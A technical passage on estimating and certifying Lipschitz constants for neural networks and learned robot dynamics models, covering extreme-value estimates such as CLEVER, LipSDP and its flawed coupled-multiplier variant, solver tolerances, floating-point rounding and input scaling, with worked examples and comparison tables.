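Image classifiers are a harder test of the method, because an attack on a classifier can prove that an estimate was too low. Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER robustness score, which Luo and colleagues still present as the extreme-value approach in their 2026 survey. Let m(x) be the classifier's score for the predicted class of an image x minus its score for some other class. The prediction can switch to the other class only if m falls to zero. If L is a Lipschitz constant of m near x, the image must change by at least m(x)/L for this to happen. CLEVER replaces L with an extreme-value estimate, and the result is supposed to be a lower bound on the size of any successful attack.

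Because the network was known, Weng and colleagues could use gradients of m instead of pairs of points. They computed the gradient at random points in a ball around the image, kept the largest gradient norm in each batch of 1,024 points, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to 500 of these maxima. For nearly all images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the fit. From this they concluded that the endpoint of the fitted distribution was a good estimate of the local constant.

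Their own attacks contradict this for many images. If an attack succeeds with a change smaller than the CLEVER score, m has fallen to zero over a shorter distance than the estimate allows, so the estimate is below L*. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, this happened for 15 to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, with changes measured in the Euclidean norm. For two other large networks, it happened for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the violations on Inception-v3 were fairly small. The true failure rates may be higher, because an attack that needs a larger change than the score does not show that the score is valid.

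They also tried Wood and Zhang's original method, which uses slopes between pairs of points, on networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For one convolutional network, the average score was 9.9, but attacks succeeded with an average change of only 2.4. The score is inversely proportional to the estimated constant, so the estimates were typically about a quarter of L* or less, even after the extreme-value fit. This agrees with the earlier observation that random pairs in d dimensions have slopes of about L*/√d even for a linear function.

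Sampling gradients avoids much of this loss, but it requires a function whose gradient can be computed. The engineers can differentiate the learned model g, but they have only recorded transitions from the true dynamics f. For f − g, they must therefore use the version based on pairs, which did worse.

The limit theorem is a poor fit for many networks. A network with ReLU activations is linear on each of finitely many regions, so its gradient norm takes only finitely many values. As the batches grow, every batch eventually contains a point from the steepest region, and all the batch maxima become equal. The limiting distribution is then a single point, which the theorem excludes. A smooth curve can fit the maxima only while the batches are too small to reliably include a point from the steepest region.

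*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a staircase function rounds the input up to the next multiple of 1/255 before it reaches the network. The rounding barely changes what the network computes, but it makes the combined function flat everywhere except at the jumps. Random points almost surely miss the jumps, so all sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

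Goodfellow writes in the paper's abstract that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction p of the input range, their slope is 1/p, and a random point lands on one with probability p. For a single input variable and p = 10⁻⁷, the slope is ten million, but CLEVER's 512,000 gradient evaluations would all miss the ramps about 95% of the time, and the user would see a good score and no warning. Goodfellow also shows that rounding in a computer can have the same effect unintentionally, for example when a saturated unit returns a gradient of exactly zero.

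Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the designer of a network knows whether it contains a staircase, and can therefore compute the gradient as if the staircase were the identity function, which it approximates. They tried this on a large image classifier with two kinds of input rounding and compression, and the scores did not rise. This answers the objection for staircases the designer knows about, but not for accidental ones that nobody has noticed.

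The reply does not apply to robots, because nobody can inspect the true dynamics and remove the awkward part. The edge of a wet patch on the corridor floor is a ramp of the same kind, and the danger would remain if the calculation ignored it.

### Noise and infinite estimates

The planner of Knuth and colleagues assumes exact data from a deterministic system, as does its extension by Chou and colleagues to machines with fewer controls than states. With noise, as shown earlier, the slopes between close pairs have no upper limit. For random points in d dimensions, the probability that two lie within a distance s of each other scales as s^d for small s. The probability of a slope above y therefore falls only as 1/y^d for large y, and the maxima approach a Fréchet distribution, which has no upper endpoint.

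Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) observed this on three machines in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*. They fitted a general formula that covers all three families with one shape parameter, which is negative for reverse Weibull, zero for Gumbel and positive for Fréchet. Using the method of Chou and colleagues, they got a parameter of 0.62 for a simulated ten-state quadrotor, 0.33 for a small real quadrotor and 0.16 for a wheeled robot. The estimated Lipschitz constant was infinite each time, and the planner could not produce a plan.

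An infinite estimate at least shows the user that there is a problem, but getting one depends on having enough close pairs of data points, which are rare in high dimensions. Without them, the fit can return a finite endpoint that depends mainly on the noise and the spacing of the data.

They train a second network, w, to predict how large the model error, including noise, can be at each state and control, instead of estimating a Lipschitz constant for that error. On separate data, they compute how much the actual errors exceed w and estimate the maximum excess, φ, with an extreme-value fit. The error bound is then w + φ. This works for noisy systems as long as the noise is bounded, because the excess then has a finite maximum even though the slopes do not.

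The full method relies on five fitted numbers, each with a confidence of 0.99, which gives 0.99⁵ or about 0.95 overall. Only φ concerns the real machine. The other four describe the learned model, the controller and w, which the engineers can evaluate as often as they like. One of these four is a Lipschitz constant for a function built from w, and it limits how much the error bound can change between the planned and the actual state. Knuth and colleagues mention methods that bound such quantities rigorously for smaller networks.

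All 184 runs on the three machines stayed within their predicted tracking bounds. On the wheeled robot, a planner that checked only the planned path for collisions, without the tracking bounds, hit barrels in 40% of its runs. The paper points out that the confidence applies to the model and the controller, not to individual plans, so it does not decrease with operating time. But all the runs on one machine share the same five numbers, so the 184 runs are closer to three tests of the 95% confidence than to 184.

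Unsampled patches remain a problem when φ replaces L. The wheeled robot's floor included a patch of rough terrain about 1.25 by 2.5 metres, roughly 7% of the surface. The engineers drove over it to collect another 11,000 training points and 1,100 validation points, and the planner learned to avoid it. If the patch had been only 25 centimetres across, there is about a 30% chance that 1,100 uniformly random positions would all have missed it, in which case neither w nor φ would have reflected it.

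### Certificates that take the estimate as exact

Other authors use fitted constants in proofs without giving any probability. In *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025) certify the safety of networks with infinitely many parts, such as rooms in a building or vehicles on a road. They check a barrier condition at sampled states and extend it to all others with Lipschitz constants. To find the constants, they apply Wood and Zhang's method to pairs at most δ apart and use the fitted endpoint without adding a margin.

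The paper contrasts its "correctness guarantee" with earlier work that offers only probabilistic confidence. However, according to a lemma it attributes to Wood and Zhang, the estimates converge to the true constants only as δ goes to zero and both the number and the size of the batches go to infinity. In a footnote, the paper assumes that the constants are estimated accurately, and it gives no confidence level for this. The guarantee therefore depends on estimates whose error is unknown at any finite sample size. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, by an overlapping group, states the condition more openly, claiming a confidence level of 1 "when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given".

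A more sophisticated sampling scheme does not remove the condition. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) concentrates its samples where the function has so far looked steepest, and proves that its estimator is consistent and asymptotically unbiased. Both properties also concern the limit of infinitely many samples, so they do not establish whether an estimate from the data at hand is above or below L*.

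The examples of Zaker and colleagues show how much such an error would matter. For each room, they use the certificate function B(x) = 0.0153x⁴ − 0.7x² − 0.7 on temperatures from 10 to 13 degrees, and report a Lipschitz constant of 116.2564. The derivative of B is largest at 13 degrees, where it is 0.0612 × 13³ − 1.4 × 13 = 116.2564. The reported value is exact to four decimals, but estimation was unnecessary because the formula for B is known.

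The reported estimate of the second constant, which involves the unknown dynamics, is 55.5. The proof multiplies this constant by the covering radius, 0.0071, and requires that the product not exceed a margin of 21.3. With this estimate, the product is about 0.4. The proof would still hold if the true constant were as high as 3,000, about 54 times the estimate. For the vehicles, the corresponding factor is about 59.

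These factors are more informative than the fit itself because they show how wrong the estimate can be before the certificate fails. An engineer may be able to rule out an error that large from basic facts about heat transfer or vehicle motion, without knowing the constant precisely. For the two-dimensional system of Knuth and colleagues, by contrast, the declared constant enters ε directly, and the worst observed error was already 93% of the bound.

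## Certified upper bounds for the learned network

The bump argument works because nobody knows what the true dynamics do between the recorded points. But the engineers have all the weights of a learned model g, so they can use its formula to prove a bound that holds for every input, however far from the data. Finding L* exactly is NP-hard for networks in general, but some upper bounds are easy to compute.

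A certified upper bound on the learned network's Lipschitz constant can be used as L_g in multi-step predictions and in grid checks on g, but it does not provide a Lipschitz constant for the model error f − g.

### Multiplying the layer norms

A network with one hidden layer computes

g(z) = W₁ φ(W₀z + b₀) + b₁.

Here z contains the state and the control, W₀ and W₁ are weight matrices, and b₀ and b₁ are bias vectors. The activation function φ acts separately on each entry of W₀z + b₀, and each entry belongs to one hidden neuron. A common choice for φ is ReLU, relu(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

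Let two inputs differ by the vector p. The biases cancel, so the inputs of the hidden neurons differ by W₀p. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can lengthen a vector, measured in the Euclidean norm, so W₀p is at most ‖W₀‖ times as long as p. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the difference does not get longer at the activation. The second matrix then lengthens it by at most ‖W₁‖. Hence

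L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖

is a Lipschitz constant of g on the whole input space. This is the norm product, and each further layer adds a factor. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used a program verifier to prove that their code computes such a bound correctly.

Activation functions with slopes above 1 multiply the bound by an extra factor for each layer that uses them. Luo and colleagues give constants of about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. For a network with three hidden layers of GELU neurons, the product of the matrix norms must be multiplied by 1.13³, or about 1.44, to give a proven bound. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, although some earlier papers used 1, which is valid but four times too large per layer.

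The norm product is often loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. The direction that W₀ stretches most may be one that W₁ hardly stretches, and the neurons may not all be able to pass on their inputs at the same time. For example, the function

h(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

is the absolute value of x, so L* = 1. Its weights are W₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ, a column, and W₁ = (1, 1), a row. Both have norm √2, so the norm product is 2.

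### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained tighter bounds by using more information about the activation function. Between any two points, ReLU has a slope of at least 0 and at most 1. If a neuron's input changes by d, its output therefore changes by some q between 0 and d. The numbers q and d − q then never have opposite signs, so

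q(d − q) ≥ 0.

The norm product uses only |q| ≤ |d|, which would also allow q = −d, an output that falls as the input rises.

Each hidden neuron i satisfies this inequality with its own d_i and q_i. Multiplying it by a number λ_i ≥ 0, adding up over all neurons and doubling gives

2 qᵀT(W₀p − q) ≥ 0,

where q is now the vector of output changes, W₀p is the vector of input changes, and T is the diagonal matrix with the numbers λ_i on its diagonal. T is the multiplier matrix. Its entries are free to choose, as long as none is negative.

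The network's output changes by W₁q. To prove that √ρ is a Lipschitz constant, one has to show that ‖W₁q‖² ≤ ρ‖p‖². It is enough to find a ρ and a T for which

‖W₁q‖² − ρ‖p‖² + 2 qᵀT(W₀p − q) ≤ 0 for all vectors p and q.

If the network can produce the pair p and q, the last term is at least zero, so the first two terms sum to at most zero, which is the required inequality.

The condition covers all p and q, including pairs that the network can never produce. This makes it stricter than necessary but easy to check, because the left-hand side is a quadratic expression in p and q. Collecting its coefficients in a matrix gives

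M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ≼ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and ≼ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Since M depends linearly on ρ and T, finding the smallest feasible ρ is a convex problem of a standard type, a semidefinite program, which gives LipSDP its name.

LipSDP is never worse than the norm product. With T = ‖W₁‖²I, the left-hand side of the condition is at most

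‖W₁‖²·‖W₀p‖² − ρ‖p‖² − ‖W₁‖²·‖q − W₀p‖²,

which is never positive if ρ = ‖W₁‖²·‖W₀‖². The norm product is therefore one feasible solution, and the solver looks for a better one.

For an activation function with slopes between α and β, the same steps start from (q − αd)(q − βd) ≤ 0. The upper left block of M becomes −ρI − 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀, and the two off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β. GELU's slopes run from about −0.13 to 1.13, so it is an exception to Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy such limits with α ≥ 0. The derivation also works for negative α, but using the usual limits of 0 and 1 for a GELU network gives a number that is not proven to be an upper bound.

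Some activation functions do not act on each neuron separately. MaxMin, for example, sorts neurons in pairs, and its L* is 1. In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) rewrote MaxMin with ReLU neurons and found that LipSDP then gives ρ = 2, a bound of √2. They derived separate inequalities for functions like MaxMin.

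### Two examples by hand

For h(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), the input change p is a single number and q has two entries. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the left-hand side of the condition is

(q₁ + q₂)² − ρp² + 2p(q₁ − q₂) − 2q₁² − 2q₂².

The terms without p add up to −(q₁ − q₂)², so for ρ = 1 the whole expression is −(p − q₁ + q₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives a certified bound of 1, half the norm product. Since L* is also 1, no valid upper bound can be smaller.

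Now let h(x) = relu(x) − relu(x). This function is zero everywhere, so L* = 0. The weights are W₀ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W₁ = (1, −1), and the norm product is again 2. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side becomes −(p − q₁ − q₂)², so LipSDP proves a bound of 1 here as well.

No other T gives a smaller bound. For p = 1, q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, the left-hand side is 1 − ρ whatever λ₁ and λ₂ are, so ρ must be at least 1. These values describe a case where the first neuron passes on the whole change and the second passes on none of it. This cannot happen in the network, because both neurons receive the same input and switch together. The slope limits still allow it because they apply to each neuron separately.

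LipSDP cannot return 0 here because the matrix M contains the weights but not the biases, so any bound computed from M has to hold for every choice of biases. The function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has the same weights and rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the bound of 1 is exact for this function.

### Deeper networks and models that predict a change

For a network with ℓ hidden layers, let p₀ be the change in the input and p_k the change in the output of hidden layer k. Every layer has its own slope inequalities and its own diagonal multiplier matrix T_k. The condition is

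‖W_ℓ p_ℓ‖² − ρ‖p₀‖² + 2 Σ p_{k+1}ᵀ T_k (W_k p_k − p_{k+1}) ≤ 0 for all p₀, …, p_ℓ,

with the sum running from k = 0 to ℓ − 1. It implies the bound √ρ for the same reason as before. Papers usually write it with two large matrices. If p stacks all the changes, A is the matrix for which Ap lists the vectors W_k p_k, and B is the one for which Bp lists the vectors p_{k+1}, then the condition reads

AᵀTB + BᵀTA − 2BᵀTB + D ≼ 0,

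where T has the T_k as diagonal blocks, and D is zero except for −ρI in its first diagonal block and W_ℓᵀW_ℓ in its last. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. For a model with 12 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is 312 rows. As *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) points out, the constraint is block-tridiagonal, because each term links only neighbouring layers.

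Many dynamics models predict the change of the state instead of the next state, so g(x, u) = x + N(x, u) for a network N. Luo and colleagues give the simple rule that x + N(x) has the constant 1 + L_N. This rule always gives a number of at least 1, even if the model pulls states together. Suppose friction reduces a robot's speed by 20% per step, and the network represents this as

N(v) = −0.2 relu(v) + 0.2 relu(−v) = −0.2v.

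The predicted next speed is 0.8v, so L* = 0.8. The norm product and LipSDP both bound the constant of N by 0.4, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.4 on L*. Even with the exact constant of N, 0.2, the bound would be 1.2.

Bounding the sum directly is better. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding matrix inequality for functions of the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), with ‖Hp + Gq‖² in place of ‖W₁q‖². In the friction example, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 1 satisfy this inequality, which gives a bound of 1. In the earlier ten-step example, using L_g = 1.4 instead of 1 raises the error bound from 0.50 to about 3.5.

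### The experiments of 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate.

They measured computing times on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The table shows networks with one hidden layer.

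| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron (seconds) | LipSDP-Layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 201 | 146 |
| 3,000 | 735 | 473 |

LipSDP-Neuron's running time grew about 140-fold when the number of neurons grew sixfold. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues therefore split the network into groups of layers, bounded each group with LipSDP and multiplied the results. The product is still a valid bound, but it can be looser than the one LipSDP would give for the whole network. They bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Learned dynamics models are often much smaller, so computing time need not be an obstacle for them. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes severe scalability problems for the deep and wide networks common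 elsewhere.

LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two competing methods on networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits with over 97% accuracy. One of the two, SeqLip, is not a certified method because it uses a greedy search that can return a value below L*.

Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds were close to the true constants, because the bounds were close to a "naive lower bound", the spectral norm of the product of all weight matrices. For ReLU networks, this norm is a lower bound if some input activates all the ReLU neurons at once, but otherwise it may not be. For example, the function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so L* = 1, but no input activates both neurons, and the weight matrices multiply to 2. An upper bound close to this norm is therefore not necessarily tight. It is safer to compare the bound with a slope or gradient computed at an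 actual input.

### The error in the coupled multipliers

LipSDP-Network was based on all neurons using the same activation function, φ. For a single input to the network, the slope limits therefore also hold between two different neurons. If neuron 1 receives a₁ and neuron 2 receives a₂, then φ(a₁) − φ(a₂) lies between 0 and a₁ − a₂. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that they could add such inequalities to the program, with further multipliers that couple the neurons and make T a full matrix.

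But LipSDP compares two inputs to the network, so it works with changes. The coupled inequality would have to hold for the difference between the changes of two neurons:

(q₁ − q₂)((d₁ − d₂) − (q₁ − q₂)) ≥ 0.

The published proof shifts the activation function so that each neuron's change starts from zero, and then treats all the shifted functions as identical. They are identical only if the neurons start from the same input. For example, one ReLU neuron may start on its flat part and another on its rising part, which gives different shifted functions.

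Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). One ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first neuron's output stays at 0, so q₁ = 0 although d₁ = 1.5. For the second neuron, d₂ = q₂ = 1. The left-hand side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

They also gave a whole network for which the method fails. Apart from a constant, it computes

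h(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1),

which looks much like a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. The weights are W₀ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (−1, 1). If T consists only of the coupling term, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, then TW₀ = 0 and W₁ᵀW₁ = T. The matrix M reduces to the blocks −ρ and −T, neither of which has a positive eigenvalue. The matrix inequality therefore holds for every positive ρ, however small, and the method "certifies" a constant arbitrarily close to zero.

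| Function | L* | Norm product | LipSDP with diagonal T | LipSDP with coupled T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| relu(x) − relu(x) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| relu(x) − relu(x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) | 0.93 | 2 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

The coupled version gives the correct Lipschitz constant, 0, for relu(x) − relu(x), where diagonal multipliers give a loose bound. But it does not use the biases, so it also gives 0 for relu(x) − relu(x − 1), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

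The theorem is correct for diagonal T, and later statements of LipSDP use this form, including the 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues and the survey by Luo and colleagues. For a while, though, the error spread to other work. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large matrix inequality into smaller ones and let the user choose how many neighbouring neurons to couple. They reported that coupling more neurons improved the estimates by at least an order of magnitude, but acknowledged in a footnote added after publication that in general only the version without coupling certifies the Lipschitz constant. The splitting method is still correct, but the estimates obtained with coupling are not proven upper bounds.

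A solver cannot detect this kind of error, because the matrix inequality does hold. A certified bound therefore depends on a theorem as well as a calculation, and a reader who finds LipSDP in a safety argument should check which version was used. The engineers can also test the bound with little computation by evaluating the gradient of g at many inputs, or better, by searching for the steepest one, and comparing its norm with the bound. A single larger value refutes the certificate and reveals a mistake in the theorem, the code or the data entry. For the tanh network, almost any input would have been enough. Passing the test does not prove that the bound is correct.

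### Computing the norms without underestimating them

Even the norm product may not be a certified upper bound in practice, because programs usually calculate spectral norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW, which turns it towards the direction that W stretches most, and then measures how much W stretches it. W stretches no vector by a factor of more than ‖W‖, so the result is less than ‖W‖ unless the vector has reached exactly that direction. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states that the result is not an upper bound.

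Suppose W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1.9, so its norm is 2. Five power iterations on WᵀW, starting from the vector (1, 1), give an estimated norm of 1.974. If three layers all have this matrix, the product of their estimated norms is almost 4% too low.

Gram iteration, described in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares all the singular values. After N rounds, it takes the 2^N-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound in exact arithmetic. For the same matrix, five rounds give 2.001.

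Programming errors can do far more damage. Tobler and colleagues examined a widely cited program that certifies image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds. They trained an ordinary network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. For a ReLU network without biases, this changes neither the function nor the norm product. But the program mishandled small weights, so it computed tiny Lipschitz constants. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and safe from any change of up to 1.58 in the Euclidean norm. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within this limit for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Their own verified program avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions.

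### Repairing the solver's answer

Semidefinite solvers stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) models this by letting the eigenvalues miss their limit by up to a small amount η. For LipSDP, M may then have a positive eigenvalue of up to η, in which case the proof no longer applies. This is typical at the optimum, because minimising ρ pushes M to the edge of the feasible set. In the example relu(x) + relu(−x) with ρ = 1, two of the three eigenvalues of M are zero. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a solver could accept ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, which gives a bound slightly below L*.

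For one hidden layer there is a simple repair. Set any negative entries of T to zero, compute M, and let η ≥ 0 be an upper bound on its largest eigenvalue. For changes p and q that the network can produce,

‖W₁q‖² ≤ ρ‖p‖² + η(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

Since the slopes are at most 1, q is at most ‖W₀‖ times as long as p. Therefore

L = √( ρ + η(1 + ‖W₀‖²) )

is a valid constant. With η = 10⁻⁶ and ‖W₀‖ = 10, the repair adds only about 0.0001 to ρ.

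The correction can be much larger in deep networks because the bracket contains a term for every layer. Suppose there are four hidden layers and each weight matrix before them has norm 10. The bracket is then 1 + 10² + 10⁴ + 10⁶ + 10⁸, and the same η adds about 101 to ρ. A reported bound of 20 would become 22.4, so ignoring the tolerance would give a value more than 10% below the proved bound.

The alternative is to include a margin from the start. In the example relu(x) + relu(−x), the choice λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.001 and ρ = 1.002 makes all the eigenvalues strictly negative and raises the bound only from 1 to about 1.001. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) describes such a margin as a way to make a rigorous check possible, and notes that solver tolerances alone do not guarantee one.

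The check must also be protected from rounding errors. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) uses a rigorous bound on the smallest eigenvalue and then shifts the matrix by that amount, with every rounding in the safe direction. *Computation of minimal periods for ordinary differential equations* (2025) converts the solver's answer to fractions and verifies it exactly. LipSDP suits such methods because any ρ and any non-negative diagonal T are allowed, so only the sign of the eigenvalues needs to be verified.

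### Rounding inside the network

All these proofs treat g as a function of real numbers, but computers evaluate it in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no L is large enough. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and adds a separate bound on the effect of rounding.

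A safety filter can use the same approach. If rounding shifts the output of g by at most δ anywhere in the guarantee domain, the bound on the model error becomes L·b + e + 2δ. The factor of 2 is needed because rounding affects both the prediction at the new point and the prediction at the recorded point, which was used to measure the error e.

In ordinary networks δ is tiny. Murray tested three image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic and have certificates from the verified program of Tobler and colleagues. Rounding made some certificates false, but only for image changes of size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual size limits of 0.14 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image.

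Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled it in the output layer. The norm product did not change, since it does not depend on biases, and the network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly. But the large numbers increased the rounding errors about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. On the most affected of the three networks, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%.

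Large offsets can arise by accident when a robot's network takes raw map coordinates as input. These coordinates can be several million metres, and between about 4.2 and 8.4 million metres, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are half a metre apart, so the network cannot resolve the robot's position any more finely. Subtracting a local origin in higher precision, before converting to 32 bits, removes the problem.

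### Certifying the network that actually runs

Engineers usually rescale the data before training, so the network they analyse is only the middle part of g. Suppose they divide positions by 20 metres and velocities by 0.5 m/s, then convert the outputs back in the same way. If the network has a certified constant of 1.2, its slope from scaled velocity to scaled position could be as high as 1.2. In the original units that slope is 1.2 × 20/0.5 = 48 metres for each metre per second, so declaring 1.2 for g could be a serious underestimate.

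Multiplying the three constants gives a bound of 2 × 1.2 × 20 = 48. This is always valid here but usually loose, because it assumes that the steepest path runs from velocity to position. The engineers get a tighter bound by merging the scaling factors into the first and last weight matrices and running LipSDP on the result. This bound is in the original units, which the covering radius and safety margin also use.

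Other steps around the network also affect the Lipschitz constant of g. If a program wraps an angle so that it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, g may have no finite constant, even if the network has a certified bound. Feeding in the sine and cosine of the angle avoids the jump. Luo and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no global Lipschitz constant, so a model built on it needs a bound for a limited domain.

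A certificate applies only to the set of weights it was computed for. Training the model on new transitions, removing small weights, or storing weights with fewer bits produces a different function. In Murray's tests, running the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic produced false certificates for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits. A robot that keeps learning while it operates therefore needs a new certificate after every update, before the filter uses the new model.

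## How loose certified bounds are and how to tighten them

A certified bound can be correct and still be thousands of times larger than L*. Its looseness is the bound divided by L*, so a bound of 6 has a looseness of 3 if L* is 2. Nobody knows L* for most networks, but engineers can calculate a range that must contain the looseness.

No gradient or Jacobian norm exceeds L*, so dividing the certified bound by the largest norm found gives an upper limit on the looseness. Luo and colleagues search for steep points with gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the gradient norm fastest. This requires second derivatives, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant on each of its linear regions, so the ascent has no direction to follow. Engineers can instead sample many inputs, or run the ascent on a smoothed copy of the network and compute the original network's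 gradient norm at the points it finds.

A second certified bound is also at least L*, so it puts a lower limit on the looseness of the first. If the norm product is 100, LipSDP gives 10, and the search finds a gradient norm of 8, then L* is between 8 and 10. The norm product is therefore loose by a factor of 10 to 12.5, and the LipSDP bound by a factor of at most 1.25.

Dividing a certified bound by the steepest slope found overstates the bound's looseness if the search missed the steepest point. For tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), LipSDP gives a bound of 1 and the steepest slope is about 0.93, so the true ratio is about 1.08. At x = 0 the slopes of the two terms cancel, so comparing the bound with the slope at that point alone would make it look infinitely loose. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compares its bounds for small regions with the gradient at each region's centre, so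 its ratios can overstate the looseness.

### Measured bounds by depth and width

Xu and Sivaranjani also compared methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. They scaled each weight matrix to a norm between 0.8 and 2.5. The table gives the bounds over the whole input space, with computing times on a 12-core laptop in brackets. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast are faster methods related to LipSDP, explained below.

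| Layers × neurons per layer | Norm product | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 40 | 24.3 | 3.77 (7.4 s) | 4.94 (4.8 s) | 8.69 (0.01 s) |
| 10 × 40 | 81.7 | 1.95 (7.2 s) | 3.56 (10 s) | 8.76 (0.02 s) |
| 15 × 40 | 1,209 | 3.91 (21 s) | 9.17 (17 s) | 33.5 (0.02 s) |
| 20 × 40 | 5,187 | 3.19 (51 s) | 10.6 (23 s) | 50.8 (0.03 s) |
| 25 × 40 | 24,404 | 2.11 (98 s) | 8.98 (29 s) | 75.1 (0.04 s) |
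| 20 × 10 | 12,360 | 4.94 (1.3 s) | 16.6 (15 s) | 149 (0.004 s) |
| 20 × 20 | 32,738 | 14.1 (6.7 s) | 49.2 (17 s) | 315 (0.01 s) |
| 20 × 60 | 2,694 | 1.62 (211 s) | 4.85 (37 s) | 24.1 (0.04 s) |

With 40 neurons per layer, the norm product is at least 6 times L* for five layers and at least 11,500 times L* for 25 layers. The gap grows this quickly because the looseness of successive layers multiplies. Width mainly affects computing time. At 20 layers, the norm product is between 1,600 and 2,500 times the LipSDP bound for all four widths, but LipSDP takes 160 times as long with 60 neurons per layer as with 10.

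The gap between the norm product and a tighter bound can be much smaller for shallow, trained networks than for deep random ones. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* reports a norm product of 26.78 and an ECLipsE bound of 17.88, a ratio of only 1.5. Many learned dynamics models are about as shallow, so this ratio is a better guide for them than those from deep random networks.

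The table does not show how far the LipSDP bound lies above L*. LipSDP ignores the biases, but the same paper proves that L* can depend heavily on them. It constructs networks with one hidden layer of d neurons whose norm product grows in proportion to d. Changing only the biases in these networks can move L* anywhere from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to d. In deep networks, the looseness from ignoring the biases can grow exponentially with depth.

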